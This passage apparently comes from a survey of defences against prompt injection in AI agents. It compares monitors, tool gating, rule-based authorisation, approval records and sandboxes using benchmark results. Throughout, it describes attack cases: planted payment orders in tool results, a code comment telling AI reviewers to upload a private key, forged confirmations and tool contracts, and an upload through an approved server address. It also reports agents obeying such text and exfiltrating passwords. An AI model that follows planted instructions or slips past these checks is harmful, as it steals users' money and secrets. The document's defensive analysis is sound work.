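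The past actions stay fixed because two independent runs could differ for reasons unrelated to manipulation. The agent works from the original text because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues gave the agent the rewritten text instead, utility fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

### One planted payment order and two monitors

AgentWatcher finds the influential text and then applies written rules to it. In an example from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, a user asks an agent to find and pay an electricity bill. A tool result contains a planted note, written as if by the user, that tells the agent to first send 20 to a certain account for "consulting services". The agent's next request is only for a date. AgentWatcher works as follows:

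1. A small model processes the request, the tool results and the pending call. Its attention weights, which measure how strongly the model links one word to another, show which passages are most closely tied to the call. The program selects three passages of about 210 tokens each.
2. A monitor model receives these passages, a one-sentence summary of the request, the pending call and a list of rules. Ten rules describe injections, such as text that tries to control payments or asks for something beyond the task. Others describe exceptions, such as an instruction the agent has to follow to complete the task.
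3. The monitor model finds that the note tries to redirect the task and take control of the user's money. It copies out the planted instruction.
4. The program can then stop the agent and warn the user.

Wang and colleagues did not run AttriGuard on this case, but its design implies the following steps:

1. The rewriting turns the note into a report that, according to the text, money should go to a certain account.
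2. The second run probably also requests the date, so the date lookup goes ahead.
3. Suppose the agent later requests the transfer in the note. If the second run requests no transfer, the program blocks the call. If it requests a transfer to the electricity company, the function is the same but the account is different, so a judge model compares both calls with the user's request. It should reject the transfer to the account in the note.
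4. The agent gets an empty result with a warning, and can carry on with the bill.

AgentWatcher raises an alarm while the pending call is still harmless, because its instructions require the monitor model to report any injection it finds, even if the agent is doing the right thing. The early warning is useful, but it also lets an attacker stop a task with a note the agent would have ignored.

The exceptions carry a different risk. Under one of them, instructions in an email from Alice don't count as an injection if the user asked the agent to read that email. This is sensible if Alice wrote the email, but someone who gets into her account could exploit it. Without a suitable exception, though, the monitor can block legitimate work. In one test, a user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the agent had also read an email from Alice asking for a light bulb. AgentWatcher classified Alice's request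 as an injection.

### Tracking where values came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on provenance. The agent must report where it got each argument of a call, and a classifier trained on earlier runs uses these origins to allow or block most calls without interpreting the text. If the classifier's result is inconclusive, the program checks whether the values appear in earlier legitimate runs and came from trusted sources. A language-model judge decides any remaining cases.

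In one environment, some users ask the agent to email a colleague called Lily. In another task, the user wants to delete a calendar event and an injection tells the agent to email Lily. A fixed list of permitted recipients has to allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry sends the second email to the judge because Lily's address came from a tool result. The judge then blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

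The judge accepts values from ordinary descriptive text and rejects those from passages that contain instructions. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this rule would let through a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number. They also acknowledge that the record of where each value came from is not fully reliable, because the agent's own model produces it. The program catches some false records by searching for each value in the text the agent has read.

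Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on 5,380 of their own recorded runs. It allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of the successful attacks, and the judge decided only 3.1% of the calls. When they applied the trained system to runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked 90.9% of the attacks but allowed only 64.4% of the harmless runs. A version with hand-written tests in place of the trained classifier allowed 95.1% of the harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of the attacks, but they had derived its rules from the same runs.

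Part of the drop comes from requests such as "pay the bill in this file", where the account number is in the file and not in the request. Sequeira and colleagues consider these requests a weakness of the benchmarks, since real users would supply at least one of the important details. I am less sure, because people use an invoice-paying assistant partly to avoid copying account numbers.

### Testing whether text triggers a call

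In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) judge text by what it makes a model do. Before each tool call, a model states what data it expects and in what format, such as a date. After the call, the agent receives only that data. This doesn't help when the agent needs a whole email, so in a second step the program shows the text to a model and checks whether the model requests a tool. If the model does, the program removes the passage that caused the request.

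Yu and colleagues point out a gap when a planted line triggers no new call. For example, if a user wants to send a payment to Doctor John and the line gives the attacker's address as his, the line changes only the address on a payment the agent was already going to send.

### Results on AgentDojo

The figures below come from each defence's own developers, who measured utility without attacks.

| Monitor | Agent's model | Attack success, without and with the monitor | Utility, without and with the monitor |
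|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0% | 57.6%, 67.4% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5%, 0% | 59.8%, 54.4% |
| AgentWatcher | GPT-4o mini | 22%, at most 1% | 73%, 71% |
| Tool-result parsing | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5%, 0.5% | 61.9%, 48.5% |
| Tool-result parsing | Qwen3-32B | 29.8%, 0.1% | 83.5%, 45.4% |

The attacks and cases differ between developers, so readers can't use the table to rank the monitors. It does show that tool-result parsing greatly reduces utility. On the harder AgentDyn benchmark, AgentWatcher stopped every attack on GPT-4o, which completed 48.3% of the harmless tasks.

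These monitors also slow the agent down. AttriGuard raised the average time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini. AgentWatcher took 8.2 seconds per check, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky calls. On AgentDojo, its monitor model did about as well when they gave it all the text instead of only the most influential passages. The rules and the request therefore seem to account for most of the monitor's performance there, although selecting passages did help on some longer documents.

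He and colleagues tested text screens and action monitors on the same cases, which compares the two approaches more directly. PromptArmor uses a language model to remove planted instructions from text. MELON runs the agent again without the user's request and flags any call the agent still makes as suspicious. The last column shows results against attackers who knew how the defence worked and had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases.

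| Defence, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Utility | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (text only) | 34.8% | 0.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor (text only) | 54.4% | 0.5% | 29.5% |
| MELON (pending call) | 54.4% | 0.3% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard (pending call) | 67.4% | 0% | 6.6% |

AttriGuard did best on every measure. MELON, which also examines the pending call, was the easiest to defeat, so seeing the action is not enough to make a monitor robust. He et al. also excluded 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either because the attack only changed text or because the user had told the agent to do whatever a file said. In the second kind, outside text is supposed to determine the action, so a test of influence can't distinguish an unaltered file from an altered one.

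### Influence and authorisation

Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the request includes her account number, it contains everything the transfer needs. If not, the agent looks the number up with a banking tool, and the transfer also depends on the tool's output. The user has authorised the same payment in both cases. An injection that redirects the money to Mallory also acts through a tool's output, so a monitor that measures influence may not distinguish it from the legitimate lookup.

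Ahad and colleagues first examined 29 sensitive actions in harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request had the most influence in 75% of cases where the user supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up.

These tasks also differed in other ways, so the researchers built 24 matched cases involving payments, emails, calendar invitations and Slack invitations. In each case they moved one value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, keeping the user's permission, the value, the call and its effect the same. They compared this authorised action with an unauthorised one that used the same function, such as a payment to Mallory.

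The score was CausalArmor's measure of how much influence the request had relative to the tool results. The lower the score, the more it looked like an attack. Ahad and colleagues reconstructed the formula from the CausalArmor paper because the code wasn't public, and computed the score with two models.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score when a tool supplies the value | −1.18 | −1.01 |
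| Cases where this change made the action look more like an attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average difference between the unauthorised and authorised actions | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases where the harmless change moved the score further | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

Unauthorised actions scored lower on average, so the score contains some information about attacks. But looking up a value shifted the score about twice as much as making the action unauthorised did. Nearly all of the shift came from the value whose source had changed, so the formula was correctly measuring influence, but it doesn't measure permission.

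Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. At CausalArmor's natural threshold, where the request and a tool result have equal influence, Llama flagged 62.5% of the authorised actions and 75% of the unauthorised ones.

Ahad and colleagues also ran their reconstruction of CausalArmor as a complete defence. Attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time, and the agent completed 51.5% of 97 harmless tasks. In a separate check, 18 of 26 harmless actions triggered the cleaning step, which took about 2.4 seconds each time. Ahad and colleagues did not measure whether this step made tasks fail.

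### What happens when AgentWatcher raises an alarm

AgentWatcher applies rules as well as measuring influence. When the outside text agreed with the user, it separated the matched actions well, flagging 21 of the 24 unauthorised actions and only four of the 24 authorised ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 24 actions of each kind. For example, when a file told the agent to pay Mallory, AgentWatcher stopped a payment to Alice that the user had authorised. This is probably because it is instructed to report planted text whatever the agent is doing.

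In the version of AgentWatcher that Ahad and colleagues tested, an alarm cancels the pending call and deletes the earlier tool results, so the agent may lose information it needs for the task. On 200 inputs that contained attacks, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to 0% but also reduced utility from 60% to 28%.

AgentWatcher reports a loss of only two points because it measured utility on tasks without attacks. Both results can be correct if the monitor rarely interrupts clean tasks but stops many tasks that contain an injection. An attacker could then no longer steal money but could often prevent the user's work from being finished.

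### Why AttriGuard did badly in one test and well in another

For AttriGuard, Ahad and colleagues ran 240 checks on authorised actions and 240 on unauthorised ones, using the same 24 cases.

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the second run exactly and went ahead | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judge model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge model | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

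The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised actions never reached it, because the second run produced exactly the same call. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall block rates runs from 36 points lower for unauthorised actions to 15 points higher, so AttriGuard may block unauthorised actions slightly more often than authorised ones.

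Ahad and colleagues then let an agent carry out 14 benchmark tasks from start to finish, five times in each condition. When the outside text contradicted the user, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it.

These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. The matched test fixed the authorised or unauthorised action in advance and recorded AttriGuard's decision. In the live runs, the agent chose its own actions and could continue after a block. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls in these runs, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. The tasks also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

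The fall from 24.3% to 2.9% also leaves out the nine authorised actions that AttriGuard blocked, and the user lost the intended outcome each time. Overall, users got the authorised outcome in 38 of the 70 runs without AttriGuard and 47 with it, a difference that could be chance. AttriGuard seemed to do slight harm when no text contradicted the user. The authorised outcome fell from 41 to 35 runs with ordinary text and from 60 to 52 with text that supported the request, though 14 tasks are too few to be confident about such small differences.

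A bug also made the tested version of AttriGuard skip its check on the next set of calls when a block left the agent with only empty tool results. As a result, 18 of 168 sensitive calls went unchecked, and two of the 18 produced the unauthorised outcome. If those two calls were in separate runs, they would account for both failures in the defended runs. A small code change restored the check.

The usual measure of utility can miss some of these effects. In 13 of the 420 live runs, the benchmark counted the task as completed even though the effect the user had authorised had not happened. Ahad and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately whether the task passed and whether the authorised effect happened.

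### Giving the monitor a record of what was authorised

Seeing the pending action helps a monitor most when the user's request clearly rules that action out, such as when the user asks about the weather and the agent is about to make a bank transfer. When the user did ask for that kind of action, the monitor also needs the recipient and amount the user allowed, and the sources the agent could use to find them.

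Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose keeping this information in a record on a server, where the model can't change it. The record lists the permitted operations and their limits. The agent must state what its call will do, and the program compares the statement with both the call and the record. For a payment, it requires

amount in the call ≤ amount the agent states ≤ amount the user authorised.

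The program refuses a call that contradicts the record and sends unclear cases to a person. The agent's explanation can make the decision stricter but can never add permissions, so an injection that gets the agent to give a good reason still adds no permissions.

Zhu and Wang tested the program on 136 scenarios they wrote themselves. It let through none of the 96 calls that clearly contradicted the record. This result shows that the program follows its rules, but it is weak evidence of how well the program would work against real attackers. They also tried 12 attack proposals based on AgentDojo, but ordinary controls on high-risk actions had already kept all 12 from running automatically.

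For the payment to Alice, a record could name her as the recipient and the banking tool as the only source for her account number. The tool's output could then influence the transfer to any degree without raising an alarm, while an account number from an email would fail the check. Writing such a record is harder if the user says only "pay this week's invoices". Somebody has to decide which suppliers count, and a rule that accepts anyone who sends an invoice would also accept a thief.

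## Experiments on withholding tools and sandboxing agents

An injection can't make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. So before writing a detailed record of what the user authorised, a developer can try removing the tools that the request doesn't call for. This stops most attacks in benchmarks but fails when the task itself needs a dangerous tool. Later designs select which tools to show at each step, restrict the arguments of each call, or check an approval stored where outsiders can't write. A sandbox instead limits which files and servers the agent's programs can reach, whatever the agent tries to do.

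### Choosing the tools before reading

AgentDojo tested a simple tool filter in 2024. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model predicts from the user's request which tools the task will need, and the filter removes the rest. If the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the filter keeps the tool that reads mail and removes the ones that send mail and pay invoices, so an assistant that could normally pay invoices can only read and summarize mail during that task.

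With GPT-4o, the filter cut attack success from about 48% to 7.5%. It worked well because many of AgentDojo's user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. Attacks still lowered utility by 15% to 20%, as they did with the other defences tested.

In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack, so the filter can't prevent it. The filter also fails when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it reads some data, such as a to-do list. In a longer conversation, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until the user asks for something that requires the tool the attack needs.

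Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested the filter again and found that it lost more utility and let through more attacks than their own defence. They attribute this to the filter ignoring the arguments of tool calls. It can remove or keep the email tool, but it can't limit the tool to emails to Bob.

### Showing a risky tool only when the task has reached it

Risk-Aware Causal Gating, the method by Iyer and Babu that sorts tools into risk tiers, chooses the visible tools again at every step. Each tool has a contract that lists:

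- its preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the tool can run
- its effects, which are facts that hold afterwards
- its risk tier
- its authorisation conditions, which are facts that a trusted step must establish before the agent can see the tool.

Low-risk tools only read, search or summarise. Medium-risk tools change the user's own data in ways the user can reverse, such as saving a draft or moving a file. High-risk tools do something irreversible, visible to outsiders or financial, such as deleting a file, sending an email or transferring money.

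The program around the model keeps a list of facts established so far. At each step it searches for the most efficient sequence of tools that leads from these facts to the user's goal, and shows the model only the next tool. If that tool is risky and one of its authorisation conditions is missing, the program hides it and offers a step that could establish the condition. If no such step exists, the program prompts the user for help.

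Suppose the user says, "Reply to Dana's email about the budget and send it."

1. The program knows the mail folder and the sender's name, so the agent sees only the search tool.
2. After the search, the agent sees the tool that opens an email. Sending requires the fact "recipient confirmed", which isn't on the list yet.
3. Opening Dana's email adds that fact. The program takes it from the email's verified sender details and ignores anything the text says about recipients.
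4. The agent writes a draft.
5. A draft now exists and the recipient is on record, so the sending tool appears.

If the user had asked only for a summary, the agent would never be given the sending tool, because summarizing doesn't require it. An instruction in Dana's email to forward the thread to an "auditor" would then have no effect.

In the reply task, however, the planted text is still in the agent's prompt when the sending tool appears at step 5. Iyer and Babu say that their method doesn't prevent bad arguments to an authorised tool, so the agent could still send the reply to the wrong address unless another check compares that address with the correct one. The contracts can also define approval loosely. In the benchmark, for example, the tool that reads a file can also mark its deletion as approved.

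To find the cheapest sequence, the program scores each one as

number of steps + λ × total risk,

where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The developer chooses λ. A single dangerous step scores 1 + 4λ, while four safe steps score 4. With λ = 0.5, the dangerous shortcut wins by 3 to 4. The gate then hides it for lack of authorisation, and the task can stall. With λ = 2, the shortcut scores 9 and the program takes the safe route. In the experiments, half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed at λ = 0.5, and none failed at λ = 2.

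### Results and the effect of a forged confirmation

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 tasks of their own. For the attacks, they used 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looks useful before it is authorised, each with three versions of the injection. The agent was a simple program that follows any injection if the necessary tool is visible to it. The last row uses λ = 2.

| Tools the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Unauthorised risky tools shown per task | Injection success |
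|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Every tool whose preconditions hold | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% |
| The next tool needed, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% |

The agent completed every task in all five conditions. Showing only the next tool the task needed provided most of the protection. The risk tiers and authorisation conditions removed the remaining 25%.

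Iyer and Babu then replaced the obedient program with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Injections succeeded in exactly 25% of trials for every model when the program ignored risk, and in none with the full method. The results were probably this uniform because the test forced models to choose a tool wherever the provider supported that, and a model shown only a dangerous tool could then hardly refuse. The full method used about 17% more tokens, mostly for the extra confirmation steps.

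The protection depends on outsiders being unable to add facts to the program's list. If a developer lets a model read each email and record whether the recipient is confirmed, an attacker can write "the recipient has been confirmed" in the email, and the sending tool becomes available. When Iyer and Babu allowed injections to forge such facts, attack success rose from 0% to 25%, the same as with no authorisation conditions. The other attacks still failed because a forged confirmation doesn't make the tool necessary for the task.

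The researchers created all of these tasks and contracts themselves and didn't test the method on AgentDojo or another independent benchmark. The results show that hiding a tool prevents its use, but they provide little evidence of how often real tasks need a dangerous tool while an injection is in the prompt.

### When a tool's contract is wrong

The program can identify sending email as risky only from the contract. In a follow-up, *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) consider an attacker who can change contracts, for instance by supplying a plugin.

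If a task has no need for a dangerous tool, an attacker can't get the program to show it just by relabelling it as low-risk, because the tool is never a candidate. The attacker also has to forge the tool's preconditions and effects. For example, if the attacker forges the email tool's contract so that the tool appears able to run immediately and produce a finished summary, it becomes the shortest route to a summary. If it is also labelled low-risk, the program shows it at the first step.

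A wrong risk label matters when the task requires the tool. If the user asks for a reply and the contract labels sending as low-risk, the program skips confirming the recipient, whether the label is wrong because of an honest mistake by the developer or because of an attack.

ContractGuard, the proposed remedy, makes three checks:

1. It accepts a contract only if a trusted party has signed it.
2. It compares the signed contract with a trusted copy and restores any field that differs.
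3. After a tool runs, it compares the result with the declared effects and discards any fact that the tool had no right to establish.

Iyer and Babu found an attack that works against each incomplete version of the defence. A signature check alone missed an attacker who kept a trusted signature but emptied the list of authorisation conditions. The first two checks together missed a tool that had an accurate contract but behaved differently when it ran. With all three checks, none of the contract changes they modelled led to a successful injection. They could try every change because the benchmark has a limited number of fields and values.

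ContractGuard can't correct a mistake in the trusted copy because it treats that copy as correct. The third check can keep a false confirmation off the program's list, but it can't recall an email that a misbehaving tool has already sent.

### A fixed list compared with approval records

Many companies already keep a record of approved actions outside the agent's reach. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a record can protect agents that look after computer networks. These agents read tickets, alerts and chat messages, which may contain false claims that a manager has approved a change.

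The benchmark has 80 attack scenarios, 40 harmless ones and 10 in which the agent should make a change that the company has approved. In each, the agent chooses one of six simulated tools. One changes a network's configuration, and another reveals the network's internal layout, which can be sensitive. Shayoni and colleagues ran the scenarios on three small models with seven or eight billion parameters, which gave 240 attack trials and 30 trials with approved changes.

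| Defence | Unsafe actions in attack trials | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Second look by the same model | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Fixed list of allowed tools | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The fixed list allowed every tool except the one that changes configurations, so it stopped all the attacks that used that tool, along with every legitimate change. It did not protect the network's layout, and all 12 attacks on sensitive information succeeded. These account for the whole 5%. A stricter list could have blocked the layout tool too, but then nobody could have used the agent for work that needs that tool.

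The policy gate allows a configuration change only if the approval record names the same tool, device and change. The record must also show an approved status, a request number and a current maintenance window. If anything is missing, the program runs a safe action such as fetching logs. The gate also restricts sensitive reads. It let through none of the 240 attacks. In a separate test, it allowed ten valid changes and blocked 90 that had errors, such as the wrong device or an expired maintenance window.

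For the second look, the model was given the user's task and the pending call, but not the planted text or the approval record. Removing the planted text made the model harder to manipulate, but it still couldn't determine whether anyone had approved the change. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 0% with Llama to 28.75% with Qwen.

The gate's perfect score follows largely from the test's design, because none of the attacks had a matching approval and Shayoni and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter the records. The gate also allowed all 30 approved changes, which the fixed list couldn't do, and this result is more informative. The benchmark covers only one tool choice per task, so it doesn't test an agent that reads a poisoned log and makes a change several steps later.

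### Rules about the arguments of a call

A network team may have approval records, but people rarely keep them for everyday email. Progent has a language model write its rules from the user's request. A rule names a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages to only one person. Ordinary code then blocks any call that no rule allows.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to do whatever an email called "TODOs for the week" says. FIDES would block such a task because the instructions come from an untrusted source. Progent handles it as follows:

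1. The first rules allow only a search for an email with that sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes new rules that let the agent read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. This gives the agent more power, so somebody has to approve it.
3. The agent finds the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient, which needs no approval.
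4. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows outgoing email, so the program blocks the call.
5. If the injection also fools the model that writes the rules, it may propose a rule for outgoing email. The program recognises this as an increase in power and asks for approval again.

To compare two sets of rules, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. Persuasive text can't affect this comparison, because the solver's only input is the rules. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

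With GPT-4o, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed close to that of an undefended agent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions made them look relevant to the user's task. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that only steered the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent doesn't address misleading recommendations.

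In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every increase in the agent's power, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% success rate therefore reflects the model's tendency to write narrow rules and seldom loosen them for an attacker, rather than the protection that approval provides. Attacks aimed at the rule-writing model raised the success rate only slightly. When a person reviewed the first rules and each later increase, attack success fell to 0%, but that test assumed a user with strong security awareness.

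*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hand-written rules are prone to mistakes and that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its rules. The solver helps with the second problem only if the person asked for approval reads the request carefully.

### Authorisation rules in a live test

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, real email and chat accounts, a web browser, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models. The success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

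All 15 attacks through group chats worked on every model. OpenClaw labelled emails and web pages as tool results, but it gave messages from any group member the same label as messages from the owner. The labels were set before the model read the messages, so even a model that followed them would have treated a stranger's message as a request from its owner.

The defence has two layers. The first looks for known attack phrases before the model reads the text. The second applies fixed rules to each tool call, based on the tool, its arguments, the first layer's findings and earlier events in the session. It then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the two layers reduced attack success from 27.2% to 0%. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the call was sent for review, so the result assumes that the reviewer would refuse it.

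Zhao and colleagues measured false alarms by running 123 harmless tasks from another benchmark. The defence sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one, so it interrupted 1% of calls. If each interruption fell in a different task, about 7% of the tasks would have had one. The researchers had added seven rules to protect the resources their own attacks targeted, such as wallet credentials, and they warn against taking the result as evidence of general protection. They tested the two layers only together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

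In another group of attacks, a code package contained a harmful function that ran when the agent imported the package. These attacks worked in all four cases on four of the models, and in two of four on Claude Opus 4.6. To a check on tool calls, the attack may look like a routine request to install or run a package. If the check allows that request, the package's code runs and can send files without another tool call. A sandbox can still block the code when it tries to open a file or contact a server.

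### Sandboxes for testing and for confinement

Researchers also use the word "sandbox" for a simulated environment for testing agents. In ToolEmu, a language model imitates the tools, so an agent can appear to send an email or transfer money with no real-world effect. This lets researchers test many risky situations with little effort. NetInjectBench's simulated tools serve the same purpose. Such tests can reveal how an agent behaves, but they don't protect the people who use it later. Zhao and colleagues add that a simulation can miss problems that depend on real accounts, such as OpenClaw's treatment of group chats.

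A confining sandbox surrounds an agent that does real work. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* described one for Claude Code. It uses features of the operating system to restrict the commands the agent runs, including any programs those commands start. It has two parts:

- File isolation lets the agent write to its working folder but not change files elsewhere. The user can also make particular folders off-limits.
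- Network isolation sends all internet traffic through a separate program outside the sandbox, which allows connections only to approved servers. If the agent tries to reach a new one, the program asks the user.

Network isolation and file isolation each depend on the other. Without network isolation, a hijacked agent could send out a private key it can read. Without file isolation, it could change files that affect programs outside the sandbox and use those programs to reach the network.

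UT Austin describes an attack in which a user asks an agent to review proposed changes to some code and run the tests. A comment in the code tells AI reviewers to upload the user's private key as part of a "diagnostics bundle". A backup doesn't help once the key has leaked. A permission prompt shows the harmful command, but only protects a user who reads it. File isolation prevents the agent from reading the key if it blocks access to the key's folder, and network isolation prevents the upload.

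The slides also explain which restriction to choose. An attacker can use an injection to leak private data only if the agent has access to that data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one part stops the leak. The task often requires one of the three. For example, an agent has to read a stranger's code to review it, so the developer should remove the private data or the network connection. This reasoning applies to leaks but not to every kind of harm, because an agent can delete files or pay a false invoice without sending the attacker any private data.

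### Measured effects and overhead

Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. The reduction matters because users approved about 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Fewer prompts may make people read each one more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't measure attacks prevented or tasks completed.

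Anthropic documents several levels of isolation for Claude Code, from a sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Its products use three designs with different drawbacks.

| | Code run in claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
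| What a hijacked agent can damage | The container | The working folder | The folder the user has shared |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Little delay | Starting a whole virtual machine |
| Does the user need to understand commands? | No | Yes | No |

Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, has the strictest isolation on the user's computer because its users are less likely to understand a command they are asked to approve. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help with the problem. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from companies' security software. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but they can't watch the activity live.

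Shi and colleagues describe IsolateGPT, which runs each of an agent's applications separately and asks the user before data passes between them. That could stop an injection in the email application from reaching a payment application unnoticed, but an assistant that pays emailed invoices has to pass data between the two constantly. The user would see frequent prompts, and the 93% approval rate suggests that the user would give many of them little attention.

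### What can run without a check

Inside a sandbox, an action is a good candidate for running without approval if it affects only the working folder and the user can reverse it. UT Austin's advice for coding agents follows this principle:

| Action | Recommended treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search project files | Allow | Reading alone sends nothing out |
| Edit project files | Allow | The user can inspect and undo the change |
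| Install a package | Ask | A stranger's code will run with the agent's permissions |
| Publish code or post a comment | Ask | Other people may see it or build on it |
| Upload to an unapproved server | Block | Nobody can undo a disclosure |

The same command can be safe in one environment and dangerous in another. Running a project's tests may execute a stranger's code, which is a serious risk on a laptop that holds private keys. In a temporary container with no keys and no network connection, that code can at worst ruin the container. Anthropic provides such a container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended.

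Edits to the working folder can cause harm if another program uses the file later. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran or processed material from a project before asking the user whether to trust it. In one, a settings file in the project contained a command that Claude Code executed on startup. Anthropic's fix was to make Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing such files. An injection in an agent's saved notes can also return at the start of every session.

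### What isolation can't cover

In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request would not have caught the attack, because the instruction was part of that request. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions in the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the passwords out of reach or blocking the upload. Such restrictions do not depend on judging intent correctly.

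But the agent needs to contact some servers to do its job. Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's server, so its network isolation allowed that address. An outside researcher showed how to exploit this with a malicious file in the user's shared folder. The file contained hidden instructions and the password-like key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network isolation didn't block the upload because it went to an approved address.

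Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function of the server at that address. It added a program that accepts requests to Anthropic's server only if they carry the session's own key, so the agent can no longer upload files to someone else's account. The program runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's server can't distinguish Cowork's requests from others.

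Sandboxing doesn't help if the attacker wants the agent to misuse the user's account. A browser agent that is logged in to the user's email can delete messages or write to strangers without leaving its sandbox. An invoice-paying assistant has to contact the bank, and the sandbox can't distinguish a correct payment from a false one if both go to the bank's server.

A developer can still restrict the account. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the credentials for the user's code repository stay outside the sandbox. The agent sends its changes to a separate program, which adds the credentials only if the changes are going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work within the project). An injection can't make the agent steal the credentials or change another branch, but it can still make the agent put harmful code in the permitted one.

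Similarly, a separate program could hold the bank password for the invoice-paying assistant and pay only approved suppliers. A limit on each payment would also cap how much an injection could make the assistant overpay a supplier.

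## Results from agent products in use

People who use commercial agents rarely write down exactly what they authorise, so the products' checks have to infer this from ordinary requests. Anthropic has published the most data, mainly about the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode screens the text the agent reads and judges its risky actions, which users previously had to approve one at a time. Anthropic made it the default on most subscription plans in August 2026 and on every plan by November.

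### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes two layers of defense. The first is a probe that adds a warning to suspicious tool results. The agent still receives the results, so it loses no information if the warning is a false alarm.

The other layer decides whether an action may run. It sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script.
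2. File edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

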